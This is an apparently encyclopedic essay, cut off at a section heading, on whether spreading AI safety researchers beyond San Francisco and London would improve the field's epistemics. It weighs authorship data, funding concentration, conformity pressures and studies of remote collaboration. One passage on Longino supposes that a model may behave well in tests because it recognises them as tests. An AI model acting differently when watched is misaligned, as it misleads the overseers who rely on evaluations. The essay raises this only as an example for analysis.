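# Whether geographic diversity of researchers improves the epistemics of AI safety research

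## Where AI safety researchers work, and what the claim says

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers work on interpretability, which means trying to understand what goes on inside a neural network. Others work on alignment, which means developing methods to get a model to pursue what its developers intend. Still others test models for dangerous abilities or draft laws and company rules. The harms they consider range from biased software to human extinction, and people define the scope of the field very differently.

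Many AI safety researchers live in or near San Francisco and London. Critics think this is bad for the field's epistemics, meaning how well its members form true beliefs and notice and correct errors. They argue that people who work in the same few neighbourhoods come to share assumptions and then mistakes, and that researchers in more places would catch some of those mistakes. How strong the clustering is depends a great deal on whether the field means everyone who publishes papers on AI safety, the staff of organisations dedicated to it, or the much smaller circle that decides where most of the money goes.

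### Authors of safety papers

The best figures on where authors work come from the *Research Almanac*, a dashboard of English-language research last updated in August 2026. It is published by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On its *AI safety* page, 21% of the articles from 2019 to 2024 have at least one author at an American organisation. The share is 12% for China, 5% for Germany, and 4% each for the United Kingdom and India. Among the most-cited articles, the share rises to 30% for the United States, 16% for China and 6% for the United Kingdom.

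ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts AI safety research broadly, using a trained classifier that picks out anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, with some false positives. The count excludes articles published only in Chinese, and articles with no recorded country lower every country's share. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* describes the first edition, in which prominent clusters included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Many of the authors counted have probably never worked on the catastrophic risks that occupy the dedicated organisations.

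The Bay Area hardly stands out here. Stanford and Berkeley, its two universities among the ten most prolific organisations, published at most 857 articles between them, about 1.5% of the roughly 56,000 implied by the American count and share. Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and Tsinghua in Beijing each published more than either of them, and no British organisation is in the top ten.

The three editions of the data seem to show the American lead collapsing:

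| Years covered | Articles | US authors | Chinese authors | US authors, top-cited | Chinese authors, top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Much of this fall must come from changes in the data. The middle edition implies about 13,500 articles with American authors, while the latest has 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, a much busier year. The count could only drop if ETO had reclassified articles or authors between editions. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate affiliation records and an expanded classification of research fields. Growth rates within the latest edition are more reliable. Between 2019 and 2024, output with American authors grew 66%, compared with 119% for the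 United Kingdom, 365% for China and 1,481% for India (from a small base). The United States grew slowest of the ten leading countries, so authorship does seem to be spreading out, though the table can't be used to tell how fast.

Safety research has still been more American than AI research in general. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, 36% of top-cited AI articles had American authors and 31% had Chinese authors. The gap in safety research was much wider in each of the three editions.

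Most safety papers also come from people with no visible connection to the dedicated field. A classification of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, had found 2,328 safety papers by mid-2026. Only about 600 had a verifiable tie to a known safety organisation or funder, including 150 of the 954 from 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of the ties, which would not change the result much.

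### Staff of dedicated organisations

Critics who talk about "the field" usually mean people at organisations dedicated to AI safety, plus the safety teams at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. A tally from September 2025 put this population at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from an estimated 400 in 2022, with 620 at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations for policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each headcount from the organisation's website. Readers objected that the tally covers organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so leaves out many academics who do the same work.

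The technical list has one identifiably Chinese entry, a Peking University group of ten people, who make up under 2% of the listed staff, but Chinese organisations appear on 12% of the papers in the ETO data. Probably very few Chinese authors work on the risks that the compiler had in mind, and the compiler, an English speaker, missed some of those who do.

The tally doesn't give cities, and no published headcount seems to. The closest available figure is a count of job adverts in *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, a discussion thread from before June 2024. Of the 112 AI safety and policy roles then on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, 61 (54%) were in San Francisco, 16 (14%) were in London, and 35 (31%) were elsewhere or remote. Adverts show where organisations were hiring, which may differ from where their staff already lived, and the numbers are more than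 two years old. Even so, these shares are far higher than the 1.5% above.

*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* is a contractor's account of mapping the whole field in spring 2026 for MATS, a research fellowship programme that plans to publish the results. It shows why headcounts are uncertain. The same person can hold senior posts at four organisations, contractors appear on nobody's list, and some charities spend perhaps a fifth of their effort on AI. Sources also disagree about the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the government AI safety institutes elsewhere. The 2025 tally lists ten staff, while the contractor's notes describe a network with no staff and almost no budget.

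Counts of organisations are no more reliable. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, a directory from a little-known compiler, listed 117 in 16 countries in June 2026, including at least one whose safety mission the compiler could not confirm. The field's best-known map, introduced in *Map of AI Safety v2*, does not show where organisations are located, because its 16 regions represent kinds of organisation.

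### The people who allocate the money

An estimate from early 2026 is that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. The money is even more concentrated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November, lists rough totals for thirteen funders, with Manifund among the smaller ones. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, about 72% of that year's listed total. It expects to give $1 billion in 2026, about 54% of the total. Both percentages are approximate because some money passes through two funders and a few entries for 2025 are blank.

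Counting funders also overstates the number of separate sources of money. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, supplied the rest. Both men are among the backers of a new fund called Lightcone Commons.

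None of this measures where grantmakers work, and their locations are less concentrated than the money. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million in 2026, advertises all of its open jobs in San Francisco. Manifund also lists Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, and the Astralis Foundation, whose staff work from Britain, the United States and Sweden. Astralis funds safety work in Asia, including a hub in Singapore. Nobody seems to have counted grantmakers by city. The case that grantmakers are the most clustered group rests on who they are and how few they are.

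### How the hubs arose

A hub here means a city or region with many AI safety organisations and researchers. The Bay Area became one partly because early organisations moved there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 under another name, apparently started in Georgia and is now in Berkeley. GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose partnership with Moskovitz and Tuna grew into Coefficient Giving, began in New York and moved to San Francisco. People who know the history say that both moved to be nearer their funders. The University of California, Berkeley, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

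The English hub grew out of universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a base for the effective altruism movement. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it sent many people into AI safety. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

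The frontier labs pulled in the same directions. Google DeepMind grew up in London, OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, and the Bay Area might well have become the main hub even if MIRI had stayed away. Governments added a further pull. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in London in 2023, and by the 2025 tally it was the largest single employer on the list. Organisations still follow: GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes a new London office and plans for a larger presence in Washington. (GovAI is a governance research centre that began at Oxford.)

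The early organisations kept their influence as the field grew. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares are among the fifteen evaluators advising Lightcone Commons on its first funding round, of about $45 million.

### What the claim says

Researchers can be diverse in several ways, and a group can have one kind of diversity without the others. Geographic diversity means that researchers live and work in different places. Identity diversity means that they differ in nationality, ethnicity, gender or class. Cognitive diversity means that they differ in how they represent a problem, what they know and how they search for answers. Methodological diversity means that they draw on different research methods, disciplines and kinds of evidence.

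A researcher who grew up in Lagos, did her doctorate at Berkeley and now works there on interpretability, for example, adds to the field's identity diversity but not to its geographic diversity. She is an American author in the ETO data because those figures are based on the employer's address. If she uses the same tools as her colleagues, she also adds little methodological diversity. Whether she adds cognitive diversity is an open question, and it can't be settled from her nationality or location.

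The claim that geographic diversity would improve the field's epistemics has four links:

1. People who live and work in different places think differently about AI risk.
2. The difference survives the training they share.
3. A field with more of these differences reaches more accurate conclusions.
4. The gain in accuracy is larger than the cost of working far apart.

Research on AI bias, a related field, offers slight evidence that where researchers work shapes how they think. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that American authors dominated that field too, with 1,145 of them on 389 papers, but that the mix of topics varied by country. Chinese authors made only 1.5% of the contributions on general fairness, and their work leaned towards technical questions and generative AI. The association between country and topic was weak to moderate (a Cramér's V of 0.231, where 0 means no association and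 1 a perfect one). Differences in topic are also weaker evidence than disagreements about the same topic would be, because researchers in different countries could study different topics and still all make the same mistake about, say, how a dangerous model would behave.

Shared training could also erase any differences in researchers' views. Someone in Nairobi who took the same courses and fellowships as her colleagues in London, and reads the same forums, may now share their views. Even where views differ, the group benefits only if people with different views make different errors and the group has some way to tell the better view from the worse. Geographic spread also has disadvantages, since colleagues in different time zones lose casual conversation and close supervision, and perhaps access to the frontier labs.

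The claim needs all four links to hold. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 24% chance. This calculation simplifies, since a link can hold partly or in only part of the field, but it shows why a person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

Most safety papers in the ETO data have no identified American author, so if spread over many countries were enough by itself, the field would already have much of what the critics want. The critics therefore have to argue that those papers mostly address other problems, or that people in the hubs don't read them. Either could be true, but then opening an office in a new city would not obviously help unless its researchers worked on the hubs' problems and people in the hubs listened to them.

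People mostly agree on where AI safety researchers work. They disagree about which steps hold in the argument that geographic diversity improves the field's epistemics. Defenders of clustering can grant that people elsewhere think differently and still deny that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks of distance. Those who prioritize variety of method doubt that location is what makes people think differently, and would rather hire an economist in Berkeley than another machine-learning engineer in Bangalore.

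## The case that clustering makes researchers share the same errors

Critics of the hubs claim that researchers there tend to make the same mistakes, so checking each other's work helps less than it seems to. They don't claim that these researchers are less careful or clever than people elsewhere. Suppose ten people review a safety argument with a serious flaw, and each has a 50% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If they all share the assumption that hides the flaw, they miss it together or catch it together, so the chance that all ten miss it is 50%, the same as with one reviewer. Real groups fall somewhere in between, but a field could hire many more people and still be barely better at catching its own errors.

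### Why shared assumptions are hard to see

In 1990 the philosopher of science Helen Longino explained how a whole community can miss an error. People need background assumptions to connect evidence to a hypothesis. Suppose a model behaves well in a thousand tests. A researcher who assumes that models act the same way in tests as in real use will take this as good evidence of safety. A colleague who thinks the model might behave well because it recognises a test will consider the same results nearly worthless. If everyone in the field makes the first assumption, nobody thinks of it as an assumption, and careful reasoning by individuals won't reveal it. Longino concluded that objectivity is a property of communities, and that it depends on criticism from people whose background assumptions differ.

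Different assumptions aren't enough by themselves to correct shared errors. *Doing EA Better* (2023) lists the four conditions Longino says a community must meet: recognised ways to make criticisms, shared standards for judging them, a habit of changing in response, and equality of intellectual authority. The essay was written by about ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk (threats such as human extinction). They thought their movement met the first two conditions much better than the last two.

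Carla Zoe Cremer had made a similar argument about the movement in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020). She thinks a group of like-minded people will collect many "mute" assumptions, which they don't realise they are making. Her best evidence of like-mindedness comes from surveys between 2014 and 2019, in which 64% to 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. Among professional philosophers the share was 23%. Cremer allows that effective altruists might agree because they are right, or because recruitment, shared reading or groupthink brought them to the same view. The surveys don't show which explanation is correct, and the agreement is a shared error only if the view is false.

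### Selection

Most people join a hub by moving there, which excludes those who can't or won't move. Some can't get a visa or afford the rent. Others have children at school or parents to look after, or don't want to live among people whose politics and habits they dislike. The people who do arrive are therefore alike in ways no employer chose, and they then hire the next group.

Cremer describes how this can reinforce itself. Leaders prefer to fund and hire people who are "value-aligned", a term for which she found no precise definition. Over time it becomes obvious what sort of person fits in, and people who don't fit leave or never apply. She based this on her own experience between 2015 and 2020 and said she didn't know how often it happened.

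Selection can produce shared errors about AI only if willingness to move is related to beliefs about AI, which is plausible. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years has more reason to leave home than someone who expects it in fifty. A hub could therefore fill up with people who expect dangerous AI soon, even if the evidence favoured neither view. Residents would then find that most of the well-informed people they knew agreed with them, and might take this as confirmation.

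Living in a hub may also change people after they arrive. One of the few arguments directly about geography came from a New Orleans resident who joined an online discussion about relocating the rationalists (the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing). He suspected that some of them didn't want children partly because expensive cities made family life impractical. He advised them to go home, arguing that people in a hub rarely consult those with very different lives and that someone with local ties can do more in a place where few others think the same way.

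### Conformity

Criticising a colleague puts more at risk in a hub than in most jobs, because the colleague may also be a friend or housemate and may help decide who gets the next grant. *Doing EA Better* cites conflict-of-interest statements from August 2019 showing that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, had given several grants to housemates and personal friends of its grantmakers. It also reports that six staff at Open Philanthropy, about a tenth of the total, had previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

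The essay argues that if funders know each other well, an applicant may reasonably fear that one unwelcome opinion will cost her every source of money. She then has reason to keep quiet even if all the funders sincerely welcome criticism, and they never find out what she would have told them. The essay doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct, and it accepts that funders who say they welcome criticism mean it.

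It is hard to measure how often this happens, because people who keep quiet leave little evidence. The best-known case is *Democratising Risk*, a paper in which Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised common approaches to existential risk. According to *Doing EA Better*, several senior figures tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders, and it went through 27 revisions. *Doing EA Better* was itself posted under a joint account, ConcernedEAs, because its writers were worried about their own prospects. They said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw hard-to-fake signs that public criticism was safe. Their anonymity is good evidence that they feared retaliation, but not that they would have faced it.

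John Halstead, who wrote one of the longest replies to the essay, thought the movement was unusually open to criticism. He had co-written a critique arguing that most of effective altruists' spending had been far from the best use of the money, and he said people rewarded him because they found the arguments good. He asked who, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered for making a major criticism. Another reader asked for a single example of a high-quality critique that the movement had failed to consider properly.

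ConcernedEAs had one possible example of such an error. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a pseudonymous entry in a criticism contest warned effective altruists about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize. Effective altruists certainly made a serious error about FTX, but so did professional investors in Toronto and Singapore who didn't live with anyone in the movement. Closeness might have made the warning easier for effective altruists to ignore, but it can't be the whole explanation.

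### Exposure

Researchers get many of their ideas from the people they happen to meet. If nobody in a city has dealt with a certain kind of harm, researchers there may not think to test for it. This problem is separate from conformity, because it could happen even if everyone spoke freely and welcomed criticism.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, apply this argument to AI research as a whole. They think governments should not wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI, because the people who produce that evidence are unrepresentative. White and Asian, English-speaking men dominate AI research, and researchers tend to be much wealthier than most of humanity and are more likely to benefit from new technology. Casper and colleagues expect such a group to overlook some harms and to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its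 dangers.

Their main geographical example is India. Western discussions of fair AI often focus on race and gender, while a researcher in India would also have to consider caste, religious conflict and 22 official languages. A test designed in California might detect racial bias perfectly and still miss caste bias. This is a good example because it shows a specific omission and why living elsewhere would help someone notice it.

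Clustering in hubs may not cause this bias. Casper and colleagues describe a research community spread over many cities, and most of its members have never worked in Berkeley or London. They also attribute much of the bias to money from technology companies, which can fund universities anywhere. An Indian researcher in London might know more about caste than a foreign researcher who has just moved to Delhi, so part of the benefit would come from identity diversity.

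### The "Berkeley bubble"

The most direct attack on the Bay Area is a pseudonymous forum essay about what its author calls the Berkeley bubble. His main evidence is an online discussion from some years ago about where to put a new headquarters, apparently MIRI's. Participants compared places on quiet, access to nature, walkability, food delivery, mosquitoes and ticks, and wanted to avoid "extremely conservative" places. By his account, almost nobody in 160 comments asked which kinds of people the staff would never meet there. The last round compared Berkeley with Bellingham, a small city in Washington State that he regards as a more remote version of Berkeley.

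He infers that the participants were looking for comfort more than for contact with different people. That seems a fair reading of the discussion, but people deciding where to live will naturally talk about where they'd like to live, so the discussion is weak evidence about how they check a research argument. He also acknowledges that other people had already suggested Austin or New York on epistemic grounds.

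The essayist most wants to bring in conservatives who care about the rule of law and classical liberals, who want strict limits on state power. He thinks that people in the circles around Berkeley can lose friends and grants for treating them as equals. His example is Yudkowsky's appearance on *EconTalk*, an economics podcast with many classical liberal listeners, where Yudkowsky mostly gave his usual account of machines with the wrong goals. The essayist thinks Yudkowsky should have warned these listeners about an AI system that could act as a ruler above voters, courts and markets, because classical liberals already oppose unaccountable power.

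This argument is mainly about political alliances. The essayist thinks Yudkowsky's core technical worries are basically right, and he gives no example of a research conclusion that a conservative colleague would have corrected. His argument could be extended to accuracy, since someone who has spent a career studying how governments abuse power might notice a threat model that a machine-learning engineer would miss, or see how a safety law could backfire. But an organisation in Berkeley could hire that person without opening an office anywhere else.

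His preferred alternative is somewhere near Boston, which he thinks would suit most of the same tastes while bringing staff nearer to courts, financiers and policymakers. But Boston is in the same country and, like the Bay Area, has many elite universities. An organisation that moved its whole staff there would have different neighbours but would be just as clustered as before.

### Whether more variety would help

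*Doing EA Better* recommended diversity along "essentially all dimensions", from culture and age to profession and style of thought. It drew 384 comments, according to *Community epistemic health*, a topic page on the forum where it appeared, and many of the replies questioned whether diversity improves a group's thinking at all. Halstead answered that much of the research on diversity is poor and that some of it points the other way. He added that people who praise every kind of diversity seldom ask for more Trump supporters or religious fundamentalists, and that some communities far more diverse than effective altruism reason much worse. His last point shows that diversity isn't sufficient for good epistemics, though it could still help a group that already reasons well.

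One reader checked a paper cited in the essay and found that its claim was narrower than the essay's. The paper was about diversity in knowledge and cognitive models. According to the paper, group members also need shared goals and some shared beliefs. The reader suggested that a team designing a better malaria net might want a materials scientist and an epidemiologist instead of two materials scientists. ConcernedEAs replied that the broader claim came from a book they had also cited. The objection still weakens the case for geographic diversity in particular, because it means that adding researchers from a new location helps only if they bring knowledge relevant to the task.

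Cremer accepted that a group can be too varied to function and proposed looking for the best level of diversity. One commenter told her that people trying to reduce existential risk were more like an interest group than a government for all humanity, and could reasonably put efficiency first. That is a fair defence for a group that already knows what to advocate. AI safety researchers still disagree about which dangers are real and which methods work, so quick agreement is riskier for them.

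Another commenter thought it was bad that effective altruists lacked geographic diversity, but defended their shared consequentialism as a natural result of the movement's purpose. He didn't explain why a shared location should matter when a shared moral theory doesn't, and the critics rarely do either.

### What would make it a problem of place

Much of what the critics describe would remain if researchers lived farther apart. *Doing EA Better* says that some users of the Effective Altruism Forum have 10 or even 16 times the voting power of others, which lets established members hide comments they dislike. Those votes count the same wherever the voters live. A researcher in Nairobi who depends on the same few funders has as much reason to keep quiet as one in Berkeley, and perhaps more if she has fewer other job options. Employers who want value-aligned staff can find them in any country.

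Other parts of the argument do depend on location. A hub determines who can afford to join, who shares a house with a grantmaker, and which people and institutions a researcher meets without trying. The critics have to show that these things affect researchers' conclusions about AI as well as their social lives. The ideal evidence would compare researchers who have the same training, funders and jobs but live in different places. If those in one city make more similar mistakes than those spread over ten, place itself matters; otherwise, the cause is probably something they share wherever they live, such as their training or funders.

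The critics would also need to say how far apart researchers should be. If Boston is different enough from Berkeley, the field could gain most of the benefit without leaving the United States, but adding researchers in Boston would hardly help if the important omissions are like the one about caste.

Even then, people in the hubs would have to meet Longino's last two conditions by treating distant critics as equals and changing their work in response.

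## The case that working in one place improves research

Defenders of the hubs answer that criticism works best in person. A researcher in Berkeley can describe a half-formed idea over lunch and learn by the end of the meal why it won't work. If she has to write it up for colleagues on another continent, she will probably wait until it looks polished. By then she has spent weeks on it and has more reason to defend it.

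Researchers also rely on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down. Someone who has trained many models can often look at a graph and suspect a bug without being able to state a rule, and a new colleague learns this mostly by watching. People also tell friends they trust about failures they would never publish. If one team's method for detecting deception in models fails in March, a team down the corridor can hear about it in April and avoid wasting the summer on it. People who share a building also run into others whose work they would never have thought to look up.

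Working in one place should help a group find its errors sooner. But most of the evidence is about whether people who work close together produce more original work or influence each other more. An original paper can be wrong, and colleagues can pass on mistakes as well as insights, so this evidence supports the epistemic case only indirectly.

### Teams split between cities

The best-known evidence is *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023), which analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. It classed a team as "onsite" if all its members were in one city and "remote" if they were in two or more.

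They used citations to measure how far each paper disrupted its field. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. The disruption score is (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*), which runs from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, because later papers cited it without citing its references. The 2001 human genome paper scores slightly below zero.

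The share of papers that were disruptive, meaning they scored above zero, fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the teams. After Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size and several other factors, including differences between individual authors, 20.4% of onsite papers and 19.5% of remote papers were disruptive. The true effect of distance could be somewhat larger, because they also controlled for how many collaborators the authors shared, and distance may be partly why they share few.

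Lin and colleagues also used the contribution statements in 89,575 papers from four journals to compare who did what. When the same scientists moved from onsite to remote teams, their chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while their chance of performing experiments hardly changed. This fits the view that people find it hard to share an idea at a distance before they can state it clearly.

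Junior researchers seem to lose the most from working remotely. In onsite teams, two co-authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, regardless of how much their citation counts differed. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for equally cited authors but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. A newcomer in Nairobi with a famous collaborator in Berkeley may therefore run experiments that someone else designed.

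Distance may not cause any of this. The journalist John Timmer, cited in Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023), suggested that scientists with new ideas may prefer experimental methods they already know. If so, they would have less need for distant partners. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) also challenges the measure, including what it seems to show about team size and change over time. Lin and colleagues controlled for both, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

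*Disrupting Science*, an earlier working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), reached a more hopeful conclusion. It followed teams that started at one institution and later split up. After a split, a team was about 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work, compared with an average chance of about 10%. But the penalty faded over the decades and became an advantage in the 2010s. Chen and colleagues credit better tools for remote work, since splitting did less harm in countries with better broadband. Their VoxEU summary, also titled *Disrupting science*, adds that after 2010 the whole team benefited when one member moved to a higher-ranked university. Frey's later paper with Lin and Wu, however, found a penalty in every period.

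These results are hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues compared the same people before and after a split, which rules out many other explanations. But they treated two universities in one city as separate places, while Lin and colleagues treated them as the same place. Distance probably made original work less likely for most of the last sixty years, but it is unclear whether it still does.

Newer studies haven't settled the matter. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, examined 1.6 million preprints and found that the average distance between co-authors rose sharply after 2021. Early citations to preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 rose for two decades, then began to fall after 2020. Venturini and colleagues suspect that the loss of in-person contact lowered the quality of research. But many other changes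 in those years could also explain the fall, and Lin and colleagues found that more distant teams got more citations.

*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that distance reduces collaboration much more than it reduces citation, and that its effect on collaboration has generally grown over time. One would expect this difference if tacit knowledge were harder to share over distance than published work, but the cost and inconvenience of travel would also produce it.

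The penalty for remote teams, if it is real, is a reason for each team to work in one place, but not for all teams to work in the same city. Ten teams in ten cities would avoid it if each had its own office, while a team split between Berkeley and San Francisco would count as remote. Lin and colleagues found that onsite teams were more disruptive than the overall average in 76% of cities, but those cities had only 58% of the onsite teams. The other cities therefore had more onsite teams on average. This comparison has no controls, but it doesn't suggest that big hubs do better than small ones.

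### Influence within a university

Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, tried to measure influence directly. They asked researchers in 15 fields to rate, on a five-point scale, how much each of two works they had cited in a 2015 paper had influenced their research choices. This produced ratings for about 12,000 works. The team then compared titles and abstracts to estimate how different each cited work was from the paper that cited it.

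The odds of a higher influence rating were 8.63 times as great when the cited author was at the same institution as the citing author. This figure is for cited works with no measured similarity to the citing author's paper. Most citations are to similar work, and the same model gives a ratio of about 2.8 when the two texts match completely. Colleagues at the same institution therefore seem to influence each other most when their subjects are far apart. Influence was lower within a department, probably because people there already know much the same things. It was also much lower between authors who shared only a city than between those who shared an institution.

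The survey had low response rates, from about 13% to 34% depending on the field, and respondents could rate only works they had cited. Some of the influence they reported probably didn't come from chance meetings. One respondent explained that the cited work was by their supervisor, who would have influenced them even from a different building.

For AI safety, these results favour hubs that mix fields. An interpretability researcher might learn a lot from eating lunch with economists and security engineers. An office full of interpretability researchers is more like a single university department, and having three such offices in one city would add little. On this evidence, the best place to work might be an ordinary university with a small AI safety group, which many cities could host.

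### The campus in Berkeley

Within AI safety, the team behind LessWrong, an online forum for rationalists and people interested in AI risk, made the case for an in-person campus. In *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021), the team announced a new parent organisation of that name and invited applications from people who wanted to build a campus for a thousand people. One member explained that he had once expected the forum to achieve more by itself, but had come to think that people also needed to talk in person, where they could exchange much more information.

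He thought three abilities would matter for AI to go well: doing excellent research and seeking the truth, responding to fast-moving crises, and negotiating when the stakes are high. He expected perhaps ten more years as turbulent as 2020 before the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities. Only the first ability is about epistemics. People might want to be in one building during a crisis because they could act faster, even if their beliefs were no more accurate.

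He described his reasons as abstract and gave no example of a mistake that people on a campus would have caught and people on the forum had missed. A forum also lets someone in Nairobi read an argument and object to it, which a conversation over lunch does not.

Lightcone later closed its shared offices in Berkeley but built a smaller campus there. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* describes seven renovated buildings that a wide range of groups can rent for events such as retreats and conferences. Many of the people who use the campus are therefore visitors.

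### The proximity trap

Economic geographers' standard reply to arguments for clustering is the "proximity trap", which Ron Boschma described in 2005. In his account, people who work close together exchange ideas easily at first but gradually adopt the same framework and assumptions, until they have little new to tell each other. If he is right, a hub could be very good for research in its first decade and much less so in its second.

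Boschma also distinguished geographic closeness from other kinds, such as social closeness, which comes from trust and shared history. This suggests that people who know each other well but live far apart might be able to share half-formed ideas while still learning different things from the people around them.

In *When Global Pipelines Generate Novelty*, Fassio, Mattsson and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 5,363 papers that scientists at the drug company AstraZeneca wrote with academics between 2000 and 2020. About half involved academics in another country. One measure of novelty was how unusual a paper's combination of cited knowledge was, and the other was whether its title and abstract introduced ideas new to the literature.

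Papers with academics in the same country were slightly more novel on both measures than international papers. International papers were more novel if an AstraZeneca author had previously worked at an academic co-author's institution, but such ties made no detectable difference in domestic papers. Formal agreements between the company and a university didn't make either kind of paper more novel. International papers with academics from more countries combined knowledge in less unusual ways.

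Only about 3% of the international papers (roughly 84) had a past tie, so the finding about past ties rests on a small sample. AstraZeneca's best-connected scientists might also have worked on its most ambitious projects. The results for distance also differed between the two measures. Past ties went with unusual combinations only when the academics were more than about 400 km from the company's nearest research site, but with new ideas only when they were closer.

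Fassio and colleagues didn't test the trap directly, because they didn't follow any group over time to see whether its members' ideas converged. They cite a different Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that repeated collaboration tends to reduce novelty while new partnerships bring in more unconventional knowledge. AstraZeneca's international papers fit this pattern: those with more first-time academic partners were also more novel. The most promising arrangement may be for researchers to work with new collaborators at institutions where they used to work.

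### Visits, conferences and temporary stays

The AstraZeneca ties were at least three years old, which suggests that time spent in a place can stay useful long after someone leaves. But these scientists had stayed long enough to publish under the institution's name, which usually takes many months. Fassio and colleagues recommend visiting-scholar schemes, joint doctoral programmes and shared workplaces, and their data provide no evidence that a weekend conference would work as well.

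The evidence on conferences is harder to interpret. In the survey by Duede and colleagues, authors who had discovered a work at a conference, presentation or class had about 1.7 times the odds of giving it a higher rating, close to the 1.8 for knowing its author personally. Because the survey grouped all three settings in one answer, the benefit could have come mostly from seminars on campus. Duede and colleagues think that international congresses mainly bring together people who already think alike, and an AI safety conference could easily have the same problem.

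Longer visits look more promising, especially at the start of a project. Lin and colleagues found that remote team members do less of the work of conceiving research but about as much of the experimental work. A team could spend a month together choosing a question and arguing about the design, then go home to run the experiments. At Lighthaven's approximate rates of $100 to $250 per person per day, a month for ten people would cost $30,000 to $75,000 before flights, at most half of the $150,000 starting salary that Lightcone advertised in 2021. Visits would also suit people who can't move because of children or parents. Returning to colleagues outside the hub could help visitors keep some independence, if formal models of densely and sparsely connected groups apply here.

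Wu is less optimistic about occasional contact. He told Katherine Wright of *Physics Magazine* that young researchers need regular in-person interaction, and that countries should make it easier for them to move. He is probably right about beginners, who need close supervision and have few contacts. They probably need a year or more in an office with experienced people, but that office could be in any city where such people are willing to work. Experienced researchers who already trust each other could plausibly get most of the benefit from a month or two together at the start of each project, though none of these studies compared teams that visit each other with teams that stay in one place.

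## The case that variety of method matters more than variety of place

People who put method first think both critics and defenders of hubs overrate location. If the aim is to find colleagues who make different mistakes, a researcher's training is a much better guide than her city, so the field should recruit economists, psychologists and security engineers directly.

Suppose an experiment on an AI model lacks a proper control condition, and a machine-learning engineer has a 10% chance of noticing, wherever he lives. With ten engineers in ten cities, the chance that at least one notices is about 65%, even if their errors are completely independent. One experimental psychologist, trained to look for this kind of flaw, might have a 90% chance, though the psychologist would do much worse on a bug in the training code. Moving the engineers apart can make their errors more independent, but it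 doesn't make any of them better at spotting the flaw. The best-known formal argument for diversity, a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, is also about how people search for solutions, which needn't depend on where they live.

Recruiting by discipline also avoids the drawbacks of distance, because a hub could hire from many fields and keep everyone in one building. The survey by Duede and colleagues supports this kind of mix.

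The argument assumes that safety research now uses few methods and that more methods would make its conclusions more accurate. The evidence for the first assumption is much better than the evidence for the second.

### What counts as evidence in safety papers

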